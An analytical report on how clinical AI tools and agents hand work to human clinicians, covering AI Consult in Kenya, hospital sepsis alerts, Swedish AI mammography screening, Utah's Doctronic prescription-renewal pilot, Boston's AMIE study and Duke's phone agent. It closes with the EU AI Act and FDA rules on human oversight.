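AI Consult did improve the notes. In 2,000 visits the panel reviewed, clinicians who had the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. The AI cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. Visits took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time in the earlier study may have been temporary.

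### A thousand red alerts

The panel also examined 1,000 of the outputs behind red alerts. The doctors rated about 92% of them as safe and appropriate (49.4% definitely, 42.4% mostly). They were neutral about 4.0% and considered 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. These ratings make the study useful for studying what clinicians do with sound AI advice.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's decision justified in only 28.4% of cases.

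Ignored alerts can't account for most of the 716 decisions that the panel found unjustified. Clinicians went against the advice entirely in only 232 decisions, so they had followed it at least in part in at least 484 of the unjustified ones. Even if the panel had faulted every decision to follow the advice fully, which is unlikely because so little of it was unsafe, clinicians must have followed the advice only partly in at least 289. They therefore probably failed most often by doing some of what the alert recommended but leaving out something important. For example, a clinician might measure a child's oxygen as advised but not refer the child to hospital.

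An "acknowledge" button can't detect when a clinician has read an alert and acted on it without fixing the problem. Penda's software can, up to a point, because it rechecks the notes after every change and stays red if the problem remains.

The 28.4% may make the clinicians look worse than they were. The doctors on the panel had the AI's advice and plenty of time, but they could judge only from the record, so they may not have known that a patient had refused a test or couldn't pay for a drug. Advice can also be "safe and appropriate" without being worth an interruption. Vyonne Njeri, a Penda clinical officer, told NPR that the recommendations help about half the time and are seldom wrong the rest of the time. A clinician who finds half of the advice unnecessary will naturally skim it, and would then often follow it only in part.

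AI Consult used GPT-4o, already an old model when the results came out, and a 2026 model would presumably give better advice. But even if a newer model raised the share of safe outputs from 92% to 100%, clinicians would still have to carry out the half of the alerts' recommendations that they don't carry out now.

### Why patients did no better

The simplest explanation is that most of these patients would have recovered anyway. Treatment failed for only about one patient in 50, so there was little room for improvement. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which was far too optimistic. If every failure were due to a treatment error, and AI Consult prevented 13% of those errors as in the earlier study, failures would fall from 2.0% to about 1.75%. Detecting that difference would take roughly 130,000 patients, using the trial's own allowance for differences between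 clinicians. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, gave NPR a similar figure of 139,000.

The trial also left out patients who needed emergency treatment or referral when they arrived, for whom a missed warning would matter most. Among the remaining patients, many of the corrections would take longer than 14 days to show a benefit. In OpenAI's example, a red alert led a clinician to notice anaemia in a patient who had come with tonsillitis. Treating the anaemia is good medicine, but it would not make the sore throat go away any sooner.

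Measuring treatment failure may even make some good decisions look bad. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients who expect an antibiotic and don't get one may seek one elsewhere, and a trial that counts unresolved symptoms and further visits could record this as a failure.

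The two groups may also have been less distinct than they appear. All of Penda's clinics had used the first version of AI Consult, and about half of the clinicians had used the second version in the months just before the trial. Any of them in the group without AI would have kept what they had learned. The researchers also added no incentives to follow the alerts, and the February results suggest that the tool does little without encouragement.

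The decisions may have improved less than the notes. The panel's ratings come from the written record, but the researchers also counted some specific decisions, and these did not clearly improve. Among patients with a fever, 42% got correct antibiotic treatment (including none where none was needed) with the tool and 46% without it. With the tool, clinicians diagnosed new high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5% without it. Either difference could be due to chance, and the fever group was small. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* puts the claim about decisions in its title, but the evidence for better documentation is considerably stronger.

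For AI agents, the trial shows only that background checks with GPT-4o were cheap and caused no detectable harm in a clinic where a human saw every patient. Only 31 patients in the main analysis died or went to hospital, so the trial can't rule out rare harms.

### Sepsis alerts and who receives them

Studies of sepsis alerts have a better chance of detecting an effect on patients, because sepsis often kills and early treatment helps. Hospitals have used software to detect sepsis for years. The software usually calculates a patient's risk from the vital signs and laboratory results in the record.

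The best-known failure is the first sepsis model from Epic, the company whose record system many American hospitals use. In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. It raised an alert in 18% of them but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

The model's alerts also tended to come late. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) recounts that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases in one test, but in only 53% when limited to data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Doctors order that test when they suspect an infection, so the model was partly detecting their suspicion. Such an alert, like a warning at Penda's pharmacy counter, comes after the clinician has already made the decision it is meant to inform.

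In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital trains on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) covers 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The new version ranked patients by risk better than the first, scoring between 0.82 and 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. However, it produced many alerts, and most were still false.

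*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) is more favourable to Epic. At one health system, 1.21% of inpatients died in the four months after staff could see the model's output, compared with an expected 1.82% without it. It is hard to believe that a sepsis alert cut deaths from all causes by a third. The patients may have been less ill in those months. Fewer had sepsis, and the period ended on 26 December, before most of the winter, while the comparison period included a whole winter.

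An alert's usefulness depends on more than its accuracy, and studies of three other systems also recorded what staff did. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, a system from Johns Hopkins University, at five hospitals. TREWS alerts the clinicians treating the patient and prompts them to confirm or dismiss the suspicion of sepsis. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER, which alerts nurses in two emergency departments in San Diego. Arabi and colleagues (2025) tested an alert at five Saudi hospitals in a randomised trial called SCREEN.

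| System | Who receives the alert | Recorded response | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS | The treating clinicians | Clinicians confirmed some alerts within three hours | 3.3 percentage points lower after prompt confirmation (adjusted) |
| COMPOSER | The nurse | Nurses acknowledged 94% and said they would tell a doctor at once in about 55% | 9.5% of sepsis patients, against 11.4% expected |
| SCREEN | Bedside nurse, charge nurse and doctors | Nurses acknowledged 73% and doctors 72% | 3.2% with alerts and 3.1% without, but 15% lower after adjustment |

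The TREWS result suggests that quick confirmation matters, but it comes from comparing patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly with patients whose alerts were not. Clinicians probably confirm quickly when the signs are typical, and may be slower with confusing cases that would go badly anyway. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, but not for everything a clinician can see at the bedside.

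COMPOSER's designers sent the alert to nurses because an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and would see the alert only after opening the right patient's chart. Nurses open charts more often, and they could filter out alerts that didn't need a doctor. The system sent only 1.65 alerts per nurse per month, which may explain why nurses responded to them in the fifth month much as they had in the first. An AI agent would probably send more, but alerts may have to be about this rare for staff to take nearly every one seriously.

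The reduction in deaths is less certain than the response. The death rate among sepsis patients fell from 10.3% before COMPOSER to 9.5% after, a drop of 0.8 percentage points. The 1.9-point benefit comes from comparing 9.5% with a statistical forecast that the rate would otherwise have risen to 11.4%. Only one of the two hospitals had a significant improvement.

COMPOSER keeps its alerts rare partly by making no prediction for patients who are unlike those it was trained on. It labels them "indeterminate", as Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*. This abstention is safe in an emergency department because a nurse and a doctor are looking after the patient anyway. On a phone line, a caller the agent can't assess needs a human more than most callers do, so the same label should lead to an escalation.

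SCREEN has the strongest design of the three. The hospitals switched the alerts on in a few wards at a time, in random order, until all the wards had them. The alert uses a rule, not AI, and fires when at least two of three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion) appear within 12 hours. The trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, required both the bedside nurse and a doctor to acknowledge each alert in the record.

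Staff often acknowledged an alert but took little visible action. Critical Care Reviews reports that they measured blood lactate, which helps show how severe sepsis is, within 12 hours in 14% of the patients with alerts, compared with 10% of similar patients on wards where the alerts stayed hidden. The share who got fluids through a drip within 12 hours was 14% with visible alerts and 7% with hidden ones. Many of the other patients may not have needed the test or the fluids, since the alert rule is crude. But staff acknowledged alerts for nearly three-quarters of these patients, so a hospital that counted only acknowledgements would have overestimated how often the alerts changed care.

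As in Kenya, the raw and adjusted results of SCREEN differ. The trial ran from 2019 to 2021, and because the alerts were introduced gradually, more of the patients with alerts were in hospital during the pandemic. Nearly 12% of them had Covid-19 on admission, compared with 5% of the others. The raw death rates were equal, but adjusting for time, which is clearly necessary, gives a 15% reduction with alerts. The adjusted figure is probably closer to the truth, but it depends on how well a statistical model can separate the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic.

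There were also signs of harm. Patients on wards with active alerts had more cardiac arrest calls, more new dialysis and more infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that often causes illness after antibiotic treatment. The pandemic may explain some of this, but extra antibiotic use is a predictable downside of sepsis alerts, and false alarms increase it.

Recent studies elsewhere also suggest that alerts change care more clearly than survival. In a Thai randomised trial, 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour of arrival with a machine-learning alert and about 60% without it, according to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, by Boussina, Allison and colleagues, describes a 2026 trial in which a language model gave doctors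 prompt feedback on whether they had met the American standard for sepsis care. Clinical Trials Arena reports that compliance was 83% with the feedback and 70% without it, with no significant effect on deaths. The trial had 301 patients, so it could have detected only a very large effect on deaths.

Whether anyone is free to respond probably matters as much as the alert. *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* examined four English hospital groups that had introduced sepsis alerts. Deaths among patients with serious infections fell in all four, but after adjustment only one had a significant fall linked to the alerts. The researchers found that alerts worked better where an emergency outreach team was available day and night. When an agent escalates a case at 18:50, having such a team available matters more than a slightly better risk score.

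### Fewer readers for low-risk mammograms

AI Consult and the sepsis systems give clinicians something extra to look at, whereas AI in breast screening can determine how many radiologists read each mammogram. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. In MASAI, a randomised trial of nearly 106,000 Swedish women, an AI system scored the mammograms of one of the two groups from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

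Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false positives. The trial's final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, also cover cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, some of which the radiologists will have missed. These occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, so the lighter reading of low-risk mammograms did not lead to more missed cancers. Few studies of alerts follow up the cases that the software did not flag, so this is unusually good evidence of safety.

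A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, and the saving came from dropping a second opinion. A nurse line has no second opinion to drop, because only one nurse takes each call. The success in mammography therefore doesn't mean that an agent can safely handle low-risk cases without passing them to a clinician.

It could apply the same principle by having nurses review every call and spend much longer on the risky ones. Suppose that without an agent, nurses would spend six minutes on each of 1,000 calls a week, or 100 hours. If they instead spent six minutes on each of the agent's 116 escalations and one minute on each of the other 884 calls, the work would take about 26 hours. They would still have a chance to catch the two emergencies that the agent had not escalated.

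The single radiologist in MASAI saw the same images that two radiologists would have seen, but a nurse with one minute can read only the agent's summary of the call. The nurse might therefore have only a small chance of catching the agent's mistake. The summary would have to list which warning signs the agent asked about and what the patient answered, so that the nurse could spot a missing question and call back.

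## Deployed agents that do the task and hand back exceptions

AI Consult in Kenya comments on work a clinician is already doing. Agents in Utah, Boston and North Carolina do part of the work themselves, and clinicians check the result or take over what the agent can't finish. The evidence on these agents is weaker than the evidence on alerts. The Boston study had no comparison group, and most of the figures from Utah and North Carolina come from the organisations involved.

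### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic's agent has handled prescription renewal requests in Utah since January 2026, under a programme that lets the state temporarily waive specific rules for a company. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 191 drugs are eligible, including psychiatric drugs and birth control. The list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

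For each request, the agent must confirm the drug, ask about new side effects, check for interactions and allergies, and find out whether the drug still works. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), it must escalate any request that falls outside the guidelines, is clinically complex or contains conflicting information. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. Software can check a request against the guidelines fairly easily, but the agent itself must recognise complexity and conflict, which the small models tested by Zheng and colleagues often failed to do.

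The pilot has three phases, and the agent has to prove safe in each one before the next can begin. The state and Fierce Healthcare describe the second phase differently, and the difference matters a great deal for physicians' workload. The last column of the table assumes that the agent keeps escalating 28% of requests, as it did in the first five months.

| Phase | When a physician checks a renewal | Physician reviews per 100 requests |
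|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before it goes to the pharmacy | 100 |
| 2, according to the state | Soon after the agent issues it | 100 |
| 2, according to Fierce Healthcare | In a 10% sample | About 35 |
| 3 | In a random sample | 28, plus the sample |

In Phase 1, the agent doesn't save physicians any reviews, though it may shorten them by collecting the patient's history. If the state's description of Phase 2 is right, physicians will still review everything, but a patient may already have taken the first tablet by the time a physician finds a mistake.

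### What the first five months can show

The agent recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated the other 28%, sometimes because the patient needed new laboratory tests. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

These physicians worked for Doctronic, and the state has since begun an independent review. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases. Serious errors may be rare, so a small sample could miss them. If physicians had checked 300 renewals and found none that would have caused serious harm, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as one in 100.

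Although the escalation rate was 28%, more than two-thirds of these escalations were worth a physician's time, compared with about one in six on the hypothetical nurse line, mostly because requests that need a physician are much more common than emergencies are among callers.

The pilot's results omit the most important figure, the share of requests needing a physician that the agent failed to escalate, but the published percentages allow a rough estimate. Out of 100 requests, the agent correctly escalated about 19 and recommended renewal for about 72. The first physician wanted more information about six or seven of those 72. If all six or seven should have gone to a physician, the agent failed to escalate about a quarter of the requests that needed one.

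A second physician reviewed the disputed renewals and usually saw no need for more information. After this review, at least one physician had approved 97% of the recommended renewals, leaving about two in dispute per 100 requests. By that count, the agent caught about 90%.

However, the second review covered only the renewals that the first physician had questioned, so it could only raise the level of agreement. A second physician might have questioned some that the first had approved. Physicians may also approve too readily, as they did in Biro's simulation.

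A larger problem is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. In a May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) compares a patient's full health record with the pharmacy dispensing record that the agent relies on. A dispensing record shows which prescriptions the patient has collected, but doesn't reliably show falling kidney function, a recent pregnancy or a hospital letter that stopped the drug last week. A physician who sees only that record and the patient's answers would probably approve the renewal too.

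To count missed escalations, an independent reviewer would have to randomly sample renewals and open each patient's full record or phone the patient. The same reviewer should examine some ordinary renewals for comparison. The memorandum argues that covering clinicians often approve those renewals from a queue with little individual review, but acknowledges that precise national data are limited. If ordinary review is that cursory, an agent that asks every patient about side effects could be safer than current practice even if it missed some escalations.

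After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its agent and physicians as no more than a "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. These findings are mildly reassuring about Phase 1 but provide little evidence about later phases, because a physician had authorised every renewal.

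Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. The state is in no hurry and considers overcaution appropriate for a new system. The state is right for now, because the pilot counts unnecessary escalations but not missed ones. Tuning would reduce unnecessary escalations but might increase missed ones, which nobody has measured.

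Overcaution also does fairly little harm here. It affects about nine in 100 requests, and the main risk is that a patient runs out of tablets while waiting for a physician. Utah already allows pharmacists to give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug that the patient is taking and the pharmacy has on file, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. That is a good stopgap if nobody answers the escalation, provided the agent tells the patient about it. It would be unsuitable if the agent escalated because the drug may be causing harm.

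### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and argued that a clinician must reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works at every refill. Without that review, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

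The state refused the next day. It pointed out that a physician reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. Several medical professionals had also examined the plan before launch and suggested changes, many of which the state adopted.

The reply answers the case for stopping Phase 1 reasonably well, as long as the reviewing physicians catch errors. It is much weaker on the board's main objection. If a refill needs a clinician's judgement, checking a random sample in Phase 3 will not provide that judgement for patients outside the sample. However, the board offered no evidence that clinicians make this judgement carefully for most ordinary refills.

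The two sides have since set up a joint working group. Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about particular drugs, and the state addressed several of these concerns in a May memorandum. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, from the list. Before each refill of the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the agent would have to ask about signs of bleeding (including in the brain), new painkillers that increase bleeding risk, and recent or planned procedures. If the patient answered yes to any question, the request would go to a physician.

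Patients on these drugs would get a 30-day supply at first, see a physician at about day 90, and then have a physician's review twice a year. They would also need current laboratory results on file.

These are much better escalation rules than "clinical complexity" because the agent doesn't have to judge how serious the answer is. But the proposed questions don't cover falls, so a patient who has hit their head but feels well could answer "no" to all of them. A question about falls would add a few seconds to each refill.

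In the memorandum, the office decided against making access to health records compulsory, partly because the list already excluded the drugs for which records matter most. Its own proposals weaken that reason, because they call for kidney function checks for patients on blood thinners and a recent blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and both drugs were on the list. The office's other reason is stronger, because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude many of the people the service is meant to help. It therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and record the reason if they decline.

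Doctronic was still in Phase 1 seven months into the pilot, but the state has widened the programme. In October 2026 it added pilots for first prescriptions of acne treatments, for refills and for pelvic floor therapy plans, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports the authorisation of one such pilot, by Nolla Health. In *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, Bruce (2026) names Legion and August AI as the companies besides Doctronic, and says the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on.

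A first prescription requires more judgment from an agent than a renewal. For a renewal, a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the treatment, and the patient has usually taken the drug for some time. For a first prescription, the agent may have to notice, for example, that a patient's rash isn't acne. The rate of missed escalations therefore matters even more, and it would have been wiser to measure it for renewals first.

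TechTarget quotes a different warning from Michelle Mello of Stanford about "scope creep", where a vendor changes an accepted tool without the level of scrutiny it originally faced. Adjusting Doctronic's threshold would be closer to what Mello describes than the October pilots, which require each company to have its own agreement with the state.

### A physician watching every chat in Boston

The agent in Boston prepares a visit instead of completing a task. Brodeur and colleagues ran the AMIE study from April to November 2025. Seven physicians took turns watching the 100 chats over a video call, and none had to stop a chat under the study's four criteria.

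The supervisors did speak up three times, during a chat or at the end of it. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE's mistake about the date of an operation. Two of these remarks concerned the patient's safety, so "no stops" doesn't mean that AMIE covered everything a physician would have. The supervisors also spoke with every patient after the chat to correct any errors.

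Even without these remarks, 100 chats would be too few to establish safety. When an event doesn't occur in 100 cases, its true rate could still be about 3%. On a nurse line that takes 1,000 calls a week, that would be 30 calls, more than the number of emergencies. The patients were also at lower risk than callers to such a line, because clinic staff had already decided that none needed emergency care and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints.

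The study shows only that AMIE can take a history safely under supervision. The supervision didn't relieve the staff, because each patient took up one physician during the chat and usually another clinician at the visit.

The supervisors described their role as mostly observing. The five of seven who gave interviews thought AMIE was thorough, but they worried about how well it would recognise urgent cases, and about clinicians relying on it too much or fixing on a diagnosis it had suggested.

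### How many clinicians read the summary

Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of the 60 they had not had a chance to look at AMIE's transcript or summary beforehand. That leaves only 44 visits, or 45% of the 98, for which the clinician is known to have read either one. The true share is probably higher, since some clinicians who didn't return the survey must have read the material, but busy clinicians may have been the least likely to read it or return the survey.

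That is a poor result for a handoff in good conditions. These clinicians had agreed to take part in the study, and the visit could be days after the chat, whereas a nurse may have 15 minutes to respond to an escalation.

The clinicians who read the material found it helpful in 75% of the 44 visits and trusted the information in 64%. They thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57%, and considered it somewhat harmful in one visit. The ten clinicians with the most patients in the study also gave interviews. They compared the summaries to the work of a third-year medical student, and said they could spend less of the visit gathering facts and more of it checking them and advising the patient.

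The choice of recipient was also a weakness. When a resident was due to see the patient, the clinic sent the transcript to the resident but not to the senior doctor overseeing the treatment plan, because residents may consult any of several senior doctors and nobody knows in advance which one. A system could solve this by attaching the summary to the visit instead of sending it to a person, and by recording who opens it. The clinic could also have used that record to identify the 16 or more summaries that nobody had read in time to act.

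### Review after the conversation

Google had already tried a design that needs less of a physician's time. In g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE"), which it tested in 2025 with simulated patients, the agent takes the patient's history but gives no medical advice. It ends the conversation once it has enough information and sends its possible diagnoses and proposed plan to a physician, who decides what to tell the patient. According to Brodeur and colleagues, the overseeing physicians got better histories, diagnoses and plans from the agent than from nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors working under the same restriction.

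One physician can review many such cases between other tasks. The agent gives no advice, so the patient can't act on bad advice from it. But the physician doesn't see a dangerous symptom until opening the case. If the dizzy patient on a blood thinner finishes the conversation at 18:58 and the next review is at 20:00, even an excellent summary may sit unread for an hour while the patient bleeds. The design suits visits planned for later in the week. A nurse line would need a separate rule that interrupts the interview and calls a person as soon as the patient mentions a red flag.

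Other services fall between live supervision and later review. Brodeur and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the French company Alan. A physician has to rate each of its replies within 15 minutes. Staff monitor all responses from Therabot, a mental health chatbot, and contact the patient if a response is inappropriate or there is an immediate safety concern. Hippocratic AI's agents hand off to nurses but do only low-risk tasks that don't involve diagnosis.

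A 15-minute limit is useful because it gives the reviewer a measurable deadline, but the service has to provide enough staff to meet it. In the earlier queue model, one nurse who received nine cases an hour and needed five minutes for each would start more than a third of them after the limit.

### Duke's voice agent

The Duke Cancer Institute's phone agent, Sage, from Ellipsis Health, most closely resembles the nurse line in the earlier examples. It collects information from callers and filters out requests that aren't clinical. Its pilot reduced the share of calls going directly to triage nurses from 75% to 26%, according to Yesil, and it is projected to save 7,200 hours of triage staff time a year.

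The projected saving equals about three and a half full-time jobs, or a little under half a job at each of the eight locations, which is plausible and worth having. Out of every 1,000 calls, 490 fewer would go directly to a nurse, saving 49 hours at six minutes each. But the 260 calls that still go to nurses are probably harder on average. If those take nine minutes instead of six, the nurses' work falls from 75 hours to 39, saving 36 hours rather than 49.

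The word "directly" may also exclude calls that reach a nurse later. If 100 of the 490 diverted callers needed a nurse to phone them back, nurses would handle 36% of all calls, not 26%.

Yesil reports neither the agent's escalation rules nor the number of urgent calls it missed, but urges health systems to track both. Most of the diverted calls may well have been about appointments, in which case the agent has fixed a badly organised phone line at little risk. The danger is in calls that only sound administrative. For example, a patient on chemotherapy may phone to move an appointment because of a fever. In simulated tests, agents often carried out such requests without asking how the patient was.

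The reasons patients give for booking can also mislead staff. In Boston, two of the 114 patients who began a chat with AMIE wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on their booking. One concern was related to pregnancy and the other to mental health.

Ellipsis Health has announced that it will build Clearstep's triage protocols into Sage. Fixed protocols would help if Sage applied them to every caller with cancer, including those who ask only about an appointment. A single question about fever or new symptoms would catch many of the dangerous calls.

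Duke could estimate the number of missed cases by matching the calls that never reached a nurse against emergency visits and hospital admissions within two days of the call, and having a nurse review each match. This would find far more errors per hour of work than reviewing a random sample. If one diverted call in 200 involved a missed urgent problem, a random sample of 100 calls would probably contain none. The matching would miss patients who went to other hospitals or stayed at home, so a small random sample would still be useful.

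### Nurses' accounts and where the work goes

Nurses often describe these tools less favourably than the institutions that buy them do. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, follows an invented nurse called Susan through a twelve-hour night shift in which she encounters at least eight kinds of AI. Wells and Park based the story on the experiences of real nurses, and used focus groups with nurses, news and industry sources to list the AI tools that nurses encounter at work.

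In one scene, Susan is about to check on a patient when a "virtual nurse" sends her an alert to go to another room, where someone may fall. Susan never learns the virtual nurse's name or location, so she can't ask whether the first patient can wait. In I-PASS terms, the receiver has no chance to question the plan or repeat it back.

Later, Susan looks for errors in AI-written chart summaries and orders and suggests corrections. An AI nurse on a screen is supposed to explain a patient's discharge, but it can't understand his accent. The patient doesn't understand how to follow up with the specialists and throws a shoe at the screen. The agent fails without handing the task back, so a human nurse has to discover the failure and start again. An agent that can't understand a patient after two or three attempts should call a nurse and tell them that the patient hasn't received the discharge instructions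 yet.

A composite story can't show how often any of this happens, and the institute, a critic of the AI industry, may have selected the worst experiences. The account can still reveal work that a hospital's own figures may leave out. For example, a hospital that counted completed AI discharge sessions might count this one as a success. Wells and Park also argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools with no guidance on who is responsible for an error.

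The institutions cite several benefits. Duke expects its nurses to have more time, and the Boston clinicians thought their visits went better. The state of Utah has heard anecdotally that patients like getting immediate answers at any hour and in several languages, and some pharmacists find the service convenient. The state acknowledges that it doesn't yet have robust evidence of benefit.

Both kinds of account can be accurate, because the people who save time are often not the people who do the new work. In Boston, the treating clinician had a better-prepared visit while another physician spent time watching the chat. In Utah, a patient's usual clinic may have one fewer request to answer, but Doctronic's physicians, who don't know the patient, review it instead, and the usual clinic may lose a chance to notice that something has changed. At Duke, the agent probably removed some work, such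 as nurses transferring callers to the appointments desk. But in Duke's endocrinology division, screening the portal messages moved much of the work from doctors to nurses, according to DIHI, even though many were administrative.

A hospital can find out whether an agent removes work by comparing the staff time needed to resolve each patient's problem in a few hundred cases from before and after the agent's introduction. The total should include time spent by nurses, doctors, schedulers and anyone who reviews the agent's output, as well as time spent on repeat calls from patients who didn't get what they needed. If doctors save 20 hours a week and nurses take on 15 more hours of work, the hospital has saved only five hours, and it needs to give the nurses 15 more hours of staffing.

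## What laws, regulators and professional bodies require

None of the main rules on clinical AI requires a hospital to give its nurses those extra hours. Regulators have written mostly about whether a human can overrule the software, and much less about whether that person has time to look at the case. Four texts are most relevant to handoffs: the European Union's AI Act, guidance on decision-support software from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), joint guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), and the international alarm standard IEC 60601-1-8.

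| Text | Legal force | Must a human be able to intervene? | Must the human have time? | Any number for workload, response time or missed escalations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding, but not yet for medical devices | Yes | Not stated | No |
| FDA guidance | Non-binding | A clinician must be able to review the basis for a recommendation, or the software counts as a medical device | If there is too little time, the software counts as a device | No |
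| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Voluntary | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| IEC 60601-1-8 | Technical standard for equipment makers | It assumes that an operator can respond | Not stated | No |

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices that use AI. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them "effectively". The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system "in a safe state".

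These powers suit a person who is already watching the system. In a handoff, someone who was doing something else has to step in, and a stop button doesn't make that person available. If a nurse stopped the agent halfway through the dizzy patient's call, the patient would still need someone to talk to. For a phone agent, a safe state should therefore mean that a human has taken over the call.

Article 14 also names automation bias, and requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the output. Qazi's trial of doctors trained to use AI showed that awareness is weak protection.

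The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out hospitals' own duties as "deployers". Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A lawyer could argue that support includes enough time, but the article does not specify a caseload, and it preserves the hospital's "freedom to organise its own resources".

The developer's instructions could still set a maximum number of escalations per nurse. The developer may specify oversight measures for the hospital to carry out, and the hospital must use the system as instructed, so a hospital that exceeded the maximum would probably be in breach. However, developers have little commercial reason to set such a limit, because it would make their product more expensive to run.

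None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. According to the amended timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, they begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. That list includes emergency patient triage, so the earlier date might apply to an agent on a nurse line.

The content of the oversight rules could also change before 2028, so a hospital that buys an agent now can't be sure which rules will apply to it then. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the Commission limit Article 14 for medical devices where device law already protects patients at least as well. The Commission must specify any limits by 2 August 2027. This power doesn't cover the hospital's duties in Article 26. A separate proposal from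 December 2025 would make the medical device rules the primary framework for these products, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

### Time-critical decisions under the FDA's guidance

American law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify for this exclusion under FDA guidance revised in January 2026, the software must, among other conditions, make its recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them. Software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" does not qualify, because the professional is "unlikely to have sufficient time" for that review. The agency adds that automation bias, which it says includes errors of omission, gets worse when action is urgent.

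This is the only one of the four texts that attaches a consequence to a shortage of time. That consequence falls on the software's maker, whose product remains a device under the FDA's authority, while the hospital doesn't have to give anyone more time.

The test also depends on the software's intended use. In the FDA's examples of software that qualifies, the use is not time-critical and the clinician "is expected to have sufficient time". A tool that recommends prescription renewals to a doctor could meet that description, since renewals are seldom urgent. But a doctor with an hour to review 200 renewals would have only 18 seconds for each.

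Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not defined when a decision becomes time-critical. The agency's examples give some idea. Software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours remains a device, as does software that recommends care for acute back pain after an injury. A decision about a possible brain bleed after a fall would surely be time-critical too. A nurse-line agent that tells callers to rest would meet the definition of a device anyway, because it advises patients rather than professionals.

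The FDA may not act on every product that meets the definition. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) explains that the agency has chosen to focus its enforcement on automated AI with no physician in the loop, and that it would need a much larger budget to cover everything. This gives developers a reason to add a physician's signature even if the physician has no time to check anything.

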